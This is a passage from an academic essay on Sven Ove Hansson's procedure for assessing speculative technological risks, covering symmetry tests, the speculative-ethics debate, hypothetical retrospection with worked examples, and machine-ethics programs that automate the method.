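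A little algebra shows what the tests do and do not achieve. Suppose the probabilities did exist. Let p be the probability of the bad effect B and u the urgency of preventing it, and let p′ and u′ be the corresponding values for the good effect B′. All four are positive numbers. Then:

if p′ ≥ p and u′ ≥ u, then p′ × u′ ≥ p × u

When B′ really is at least as probable and at least as urgent as B, the test therefore gives the same result as an expected value calculation, without requiring numerical probabilities or values. If B′ is more urgent but B is more probable, the test gives no answer.

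Hansson's reply depends on the difficult case in which nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. Being unable to rank the probabilities doesn't show that they are equal, since they might really be 1/1,000 for the harm and 1/1,000,000 for the benefit. Betz points out that most Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, seem to accept that there are no objective probabilities to start from without data. Hansson can answer that he is only denying that either side has given a reason to prefer its own possibility, not assigning the two equal probabilities. This is enough to cancel an argument, but it doesn't show that the harm and the benefit are in balance.

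### Irreversible effects and the seriousness of an argument

Two equally plausible effects do not cancel out if one of them matters more. Suppose nobody can say whether nanotechnology is more likely to produce cheap solar energy or self-replicating machines that replace humanity. If people postpone the technology, they may still get cheap energy later or by other means, but nobody could undo the end of humanity. Preventing the disaster is therefore more urgent than obtaining the benefit, so the condition about urgency is not met, and the argument against nanotechnology passes the test of alternative effects.

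Irreversibility thus affects the tests through the judgement of urgency, which is largely up to the assessor. It can count for or against a technology, since a patient who dies of blocked arteries while a nanotechnological treatment is on hold also suffers an irreversible loss. The loss from self-replicating machines differs because it would have no limits, which is one of the criteria in the procedure's fourth step.

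The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer met all of these criteria. They were new compounds, so there was little experience with them. They spread around the world, remained in the atmosphere for decades, and disturbed a complex natural system. A device that delivers drugs inside the body is also new and acts on a complex system, but doctors can try it on a few patients and stop. The collider became a less serious case when physicists pointed out that similar collisions had always occurred in nature, which made it much less novel than it had seemed.

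In Hansson's procedure, the symmetry tests come before the judgement of seriousness, so an assessor who decides too quickly that two effects are evenly matched may discard an argument that deserved more attention. It would be safer to consider the criteria for seriousness earlier, when comparing how urgent the two effects are.

### The dispute over speculative ethics

Nanotechnology led other philosophers to ask whether ethicists should be discussing such remote possibilities at all. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised both supporters and opponents of human enhancement for what he called speculative ethics. He argued that they began with a technology that might be possible, then presented a consequence that demanded attention at once, as if the technology were no longer hypothetical.

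In the debate about ageing, for example, Nordmann does not dispute that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was comparable to murder. But some enthusiasts turn this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Nordmann contrasts this claim with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if global warming continues. People respond to that warning by asking whether the warming will continue and how to stop it, which is the right response because it directs them to present conditions.

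Nordmann also regards ethical concern as a scarce resource. Ethicists who devote it to immortality have less left for current issues, such as the toxicity of nanoparticles. He and Arie Rip later recommended a "reality check" before ethical discussion begins. *From Nano to Quantum* describes this check as examining the quality of the promises, for instance by remembering that not everything physically possible is technically feasible. The check resembles the second step of Hansson's procedure.

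Similar arguments occur in genetics. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* criticises Maxwell Mehlman for assuming that genetic enhancement will be powerful and privately sold, and will therefore quickly create a genetic underclass. Using Hansson's procedure, one could check scientifically whether the many genes involved can be edited, and test for alternative causes by considering whether unequal schooling and medical care would produce an underclass anyway.

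In his 2020 article, Hansson largely agrees with Nordmann. He accepts far-fetched examples in basic moral philosophy if the theory is meant to cover them. In applied ethics, he considers them harmful when they distract from urgent problems. He complains that ethicists of neuroscience discuss mind reading and remote control, although nobody seems to have proposed a credible way to connect a machine to more than a tiny fraction of the brain's activity. Personality changes, by contrast, are a known side effect of some brain operations, so they are a reasonable concern with new implants. In 2024, Hansson added that ethicists have much to learn from technology assessors, who concentrate on reasonably plausible futures.

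Hansson also warns that precautions can stay in place after they are no longer needed. In the 1980s many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from giving blood, to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Better tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one in 2020. This is a reason to repeat the assessment when new evidence arrives, not a reason to avoid precautions, since the danger of HIV was real.

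Hansson can mostly dismiss speculation in this way and still take mere possibilities seriously. His procedure is meant to eliminate bad arguments. It eliminates the one about polywater but not the warning about the pistol, because everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills and putting it down has no downside. Still, his attitude seems to have hardened. In 2005 he answered the fear of mind-controlling implants with an opposite possibility, and in 2020 he treated that fear as a distraction from patients' real problems.

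Hansson and those who defend speculation disagree partly about who has the burden of proof. He quotes Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, who observed in 2007 that people had once thought telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers impossible or impractical, and suggested treating most possibilities as reasonable until someone proves otherwise. But their list contains only inventions that succeeded, and nobody could investigate every possibility, because there are unlimited possibilities.

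The method gives less help with selecting which possibilities to consider before the testing starts. Hopster, writing on how values may change in future, would exclude possibilities with no serious chance of becoming real, but notes that few people have considered what such a plausibility requirement should involve. According to Betz, Hansson argued in 1997 that where the line is drawn between possible and impossible influences a decision as much as the choice of rule for making it.

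*Ethics Readiness of Technology* lists Palm and Hansson's ethical technology assessment among the methods that can become speculative when a technology's uses are still uncertain. Starting from what is already known, as Palm and Hansson recommend, reduces this risk, but an assessor who considers only familiar uses will miss others. The Post Office official who saw no need for telephones in 1879 was judging by what seemed plausible at the time. An assessor might therefore include a few scenarios that the experts consider unlikely, but draw no conclusions from them before applying the tests.

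## Choosing a decision that can be defended later

Hypothetical retrospection, the last of Hansson's five steps, is a way to choose between options after eliminating the weaker arguments. The decision-maker imagines looking back on each option from several later moments, including some when things have gone badly, and asks whether the choice was morally acceptable. Hansson proposed it in 2007 as an alternative to maximising expected utility, the usual rule in risk analysis, which selects the option whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted average value.

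Hansson complains that people rarely defend a decision by its expected utility after an accident. A company whose plant has exploded could say that explosions were among the expected harms of a policy that was beneficial overall. Instead, companies usually admit they should have done more, or blame someone else. Accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, not whether an expected utility calculation could justify the accident.

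This counts against using the rule alone for public decisions, because an authority should be able to give the victims of an accident the same reasons it gave beforehand. It doesn't prove the rule wrong, since a company has legal and commercial reasons to apologise even if its calculation was correct.

### The procedure

The procedure has four parts:

1. List the alternatives.
2. For each one, search for the branches (possible courses of events after the decision) in which it would be hardest to defend.
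3. Imagine a later moment in each of these branches, and judge the decision from there, using one's present values and what one was justified in believing when the decision was made.
4. Choose an alternative that is morally acceptable from every such viewpoint.

The judgement covers everything that happens up to the imagined moment, so harm along the way still counts even if the final outcome is good. An alternative doesn't have to be the best available, only acceptable, and more than one may be acceptable.

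Assessors cannot trace possible futures indefinitely. Hansson expects that the search will usually reach a natural stopping point, because effects become more uncertain further into the future and the differences between options shrink. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer stayed in the atmosphere for decades, which shows the danger of stopping too early.

The imagined moments also have to be comparable. Suppose someone can have either 10,000 euros in a month or a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 30,000 euros in a year. After one month, she would know what she had gained by taking the money, but not whether the ticket would win. Hansson therefore sets the retrospection a year ahead, when the result is known whichever option she chose. Comparing a new drug with an old one after six months would likewise be too early if the new drug's side effects take five years to appear.

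### Why this is different from avoiding regret

Hansson starts from the common warning "Don't do that, you'll regret it," but he does not recommend avoiding regret, because people can regret decisions that were right. Someone who declines to invest her savings in a risky company may regret it when the company booms and still think she decided correctly given what she knew.

Hansson's main example is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. The building goes out of use without a fire, but the owner can still defend the purchase because, when he made it, he had to consider branches in which the alarm would have saved lives. If there is a fire instead, and a much more expensive sprinkler system would have limited the damage, the owner may regret not buying one. He can still reply that a fire was improbable and that the cost of sprinklers would have ruled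 out other investments. Whichever branch occurs, he may defend his decision by appealing to all the others that were possible at the time.

Hansson holds the decision-maker only to the moral values she has now, so his method also differs from predicting regret. John Rawls had advised acting so that one need never blame oneself later, and Bernard Williams objected that this neglected changes in preferences. Hansson avoids this problem, but his method does not help when a technology changes people's values, as the contraceptive pill did.

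### When no option is acceptable in every branch

Sometimes every alternative is unacceptable in at least one branch. Precautions sufficient for a very improbable accident may be so costly that nobody could defend them in the much more likely branches where no accident happens. Hansson regards this as a kind of moral dilemma and recommends the alternative that comes closest to being acceptable in every branch.

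Let f(a,v) be the degree to which alternative a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, with 0 meaning no violation. The rule is to choose an alternative a such that, for every alternative a′:

max f(a,v) ≤ max f(a′,v), with each maximum taken over all viewpoints v

In other words, the decision-maker chooses the alternative whose highest score is lowest. Hansson calls this formula "somewhat overexact".

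In an invented example, a regulator must decide on a device that carries drugs to a particular organ. The regulator can approve the device now, release it in stages to small groups of patients, or ban it. The table gives scores for three branches.

| Option | The device does serious harm | It brings a large benefit without harm | It has little effect | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
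| Staged release | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ban | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Approval is hardest to defend if the device proves toxic, because thousands of people would have received it before anyone had long-term data. The ban is hardest to defend if another country approves the device and it saves lives there. Staged release is not fully acceptable in any branch, because a few patients are harmed in the first, others wait for a good treatment in the second, and the trials waste some money in the third. But its worst score is only 3, so the regulator should choose it.

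Now suppose the regulator has good evidence that serious harm is extremely improbable. Approval is then much easier to defend even if the harm occurs, so its score in that branch falls from 9 to 2. Staged release also becomes easier to defend in that branch, but harder to defend in the beneficial branch, where patients waited because of a remote danger. If the worst score for staged release remains 3, approval is now the better choice because its worst score is 2.

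Unlike Hansson's rule, ordinary *maximin* ignores probabilities and selects the option with the best worst outcome. Under maximin, the possible poisoning of thousands of patients counts fully against approval whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million. In Hansson's rule, the probabilities known at the time already affect f, so multiplying the scores by the branch probabilities would count them twice.

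### Does looking back add anything?

One objection is that the imagined journey is unnecessary, because a decision-maker who relies on her present values and knowledge could weigh the options directly. Hansson replies that hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and can therefore change the result. He compares this to considering a decision from the perspective of the other people concerned. The simplest version of his advice, addressed to risk managers, is to make a decision that they can defend even if an accident happens.

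This is a plausible psychological defence of the method. A manager who imagines explaining to a widow why there was only one fire exit may notice a duty that did not appear in the cost estimates. But in 2007 there were no empirical data from applying the method. Hansson could only point to experience in risk management, where people disagree after an accident mostly about who should have acted and seldom about what should have been done. He hoped that imagining accidents might produce some of the same agreement beforehand. It may produce less, because after a real accident everyone knows which safeguard failed, while beforehand many different safeguards could fail.

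The restriction to earlier knowledge also creates a logical difficulty. If the regulator approved the device on inadequate evidence, it was equally careless whether or not anyone was later poisoned, so it is unclear why approval should score 9 in one branch and 0 in another. The scores could be read as the strength of people's complaints in each branch, since poisoned patients have a complaint against a careless regulator and healthy ones have hardly any. On this reading, the method directs attention to the people with the strongest complaints, which a direct weighing might obscure by averaging. But someone who thinks carelessness is equally wrong however things turn out should give approval the same score in every branch, and then the choice of viewpoint matters only as an aid to imagination.

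The method also cannot fully protect a decision from later criticism. Hansson notes that an accident gives people a reason to ask whether they were justified in thinking it improbable. Imagining an accident provides no evidence about how probable it was, so a decision that passed the test may still look worse after a real accident.

### Who sets the scores?

Hypothetical retrospection is a framework for argument, not a complete moral theory. Hansson compares it to Rawls's *original position*, the imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice, rather than to the principles themselves. The framework doesn't supply the values, so someone has to decide whether poisoned patients have a stronger complaint than untreated ones. A manufacturer and a patients' association might score the table differently.

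The rule requires less measurement than expected utility. Only the order of the scores matters, so changing the 9 to 900 would not affect the choice. The regulator does not have to say how many times worse one violation is than another, but it still has to compare violations of different kinds, such as exposing people to danger and withholding a treatment from them.

A similar problem arises in the debate about *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. A popular proposal is to score each option under several theories, weight the scores by one's confidence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest total. But van de Poel argues in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) that there may be no common scale for these scores. In a pandemic, for example, a utilitarian might count the benefits of a lockdown while a libertarian counts infringements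 of liberty. A weighted total also leaves a government without moral reasons to give the public for its decision, and van de Poel considers such reasons essential when a decision affects much of the population. He prefers deliberation that aims at coherence, for example through reflective equilibrium.

A committee using Hansson's rule would face the problem of comparison if its members scored the branches by different theories. But it could more easily justify the result, because it could name the branch that counted most heavily against each option and explain why.

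The division into branches can also affect the result. An assessor could make almost any option look harmless by splitting "serious harm" into ten kinds, each with a tenth of the probability, and scoring each branch in isolation. Every one of them may then seem too improbable to count against approval. Hansson's procedure allows the assessor to avoid this by taking the other nine into account when judging from any one branch.

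### Caution, uncertainty and expected values

Because only the worst score counts, an option that scores 3 in every branch beats one that scores 4 in a single branch and 0 in all the others. This rule is cautious, perhaps too cautious. But it isn't biased towards doing nothing, since a ban can also be hard to defend, as the ban on the drug device was.

Uncertainty can even give people more freedom. A man buying theatre tickets for his wife's birthday should probably choose the play she would prefer, if he knows which one that is. If he has hardly any idea, he may choose the one he would like to see himself. Hansson calls this *uncertainty transduction* and also applies it to probabilities. Suppose the best estimates give one drug a 70% chance of curing a patient and another an 80% chance, with no other relevant differences between them. The physician arguably has to prescribe the second drug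 if the estimates are well founded, but she has more choice if they are poorly founded.

This principle could reward a manufacturer for not testing its product, because the manufacturer might claim more freedom while the risks remain uncertain. Hansson's wording offers some protection, because it refers to what the decision-maker was *justified* in believing, and a company that avoided an easy test may not have been justified in thinking its product safe. An assessor can also include "test it first" among the alternatives, so that the company has to defend its decision not to test in the branch where the product proves harmful.

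Hypothetical retrospection still leaves room for expected values in some decisions. If a country expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, and its only aim is to reduce the total, it should make them compulsory. Looking back from a year with optional belts, the government would have to defend about 100 additional deaths. Hansson accepts the calculation here because chance variations largely cancel out over many accidents. If the deaths were independent, the yearly totals would typically vary by about 17 around 300 and by 20 around 400, much less than the difference of 100. A decision about a single nuclear plant does not cover many accidents over which chance could even out, so the average may be far from anything that actually happens.

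### Attempts to automate the procedure

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build ethical reasoning into computer systems, have turned hypothetical retrospection into a program. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues worked from the version in Hansson's book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). They found no steps there for comparing branches, so they supplied their own. The program first assumes that every action was acceptable in every branch, then looks for objections from the branches of other actions. An objection succeeds if the other branch avoids violating some moral principle and the other action was also less likely to violate it. The second condition keeps an action from being faulted merely for bad luck.

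Their test case is a university library system. A student is revising the night before an exam, and other students' loan records show that one book is very useful. Recommending it would use their data without permission. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it, and using it raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out. The researchers tried five sets of values. The expected values in the table follow from their figures.

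| What counts | Expected value: recommend | Expected value: ignore | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Also, others finding out is worth −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Also, others finding out is worth −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out is immeasurably worse than failing | No common scale | No common scale | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, but misusing data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

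In the first three cases, the program necessarily chooses the action with the higher expected value. When only a single numerical value counts, an objection to an action can succeed only if it is based on an alternative with at least as high an expected value, so no objection defeats the action with the highest. The program therefore reproduces the rule that Hansson wanted to replace, unless the user adds another kind of moral consideration.

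The last case does this. Recommending the book is unacceptable in every branch because it always misuses data. Ignoring the book is unacceptable only if the student fails, which has a probability of 70%. The program selects ignoring the book because its fallback rule maximises the total probability of acceptable branches. This is not Hansson's rule. In the drug device example, if only a score of 0 counted as acceptable, staged release would rank last because it is slightly objectionable in every branch. Approval would rank first whenever serious harm was less likely than not, however severe the harm.

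Kolker and colleagues acknowledge other limitations of the program. If one value ranks immeasurably above another, the program gives priority to any chance of achieving it, however small. It might, for example, trade a lifetime's supply of apples for a remote chance of a holiday in Hawaii. Hansson's procedure covers the whole course of events, but the program evaluates branches only by their final outcomes, so it may miss suffering for which someone later receives compensation.

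A later version can plan sequences of actions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute period, and Carla has a 10% chance if he takes hers. When both lives had equal priority, the planner chose theft, but it still registered a moral dilemma because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway. When Carla's life took priority, Hal had to wait at home. When an absolute rule against stealing was added with the same priority as the two lives, the planner still chose theft, but the choice was harder to defend.

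These answers are reasonable, but the planner needs a complete model of the situation, with a probability for every step. People lack such a model when they assess a new technology under great uncertainty. Even with one, the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.
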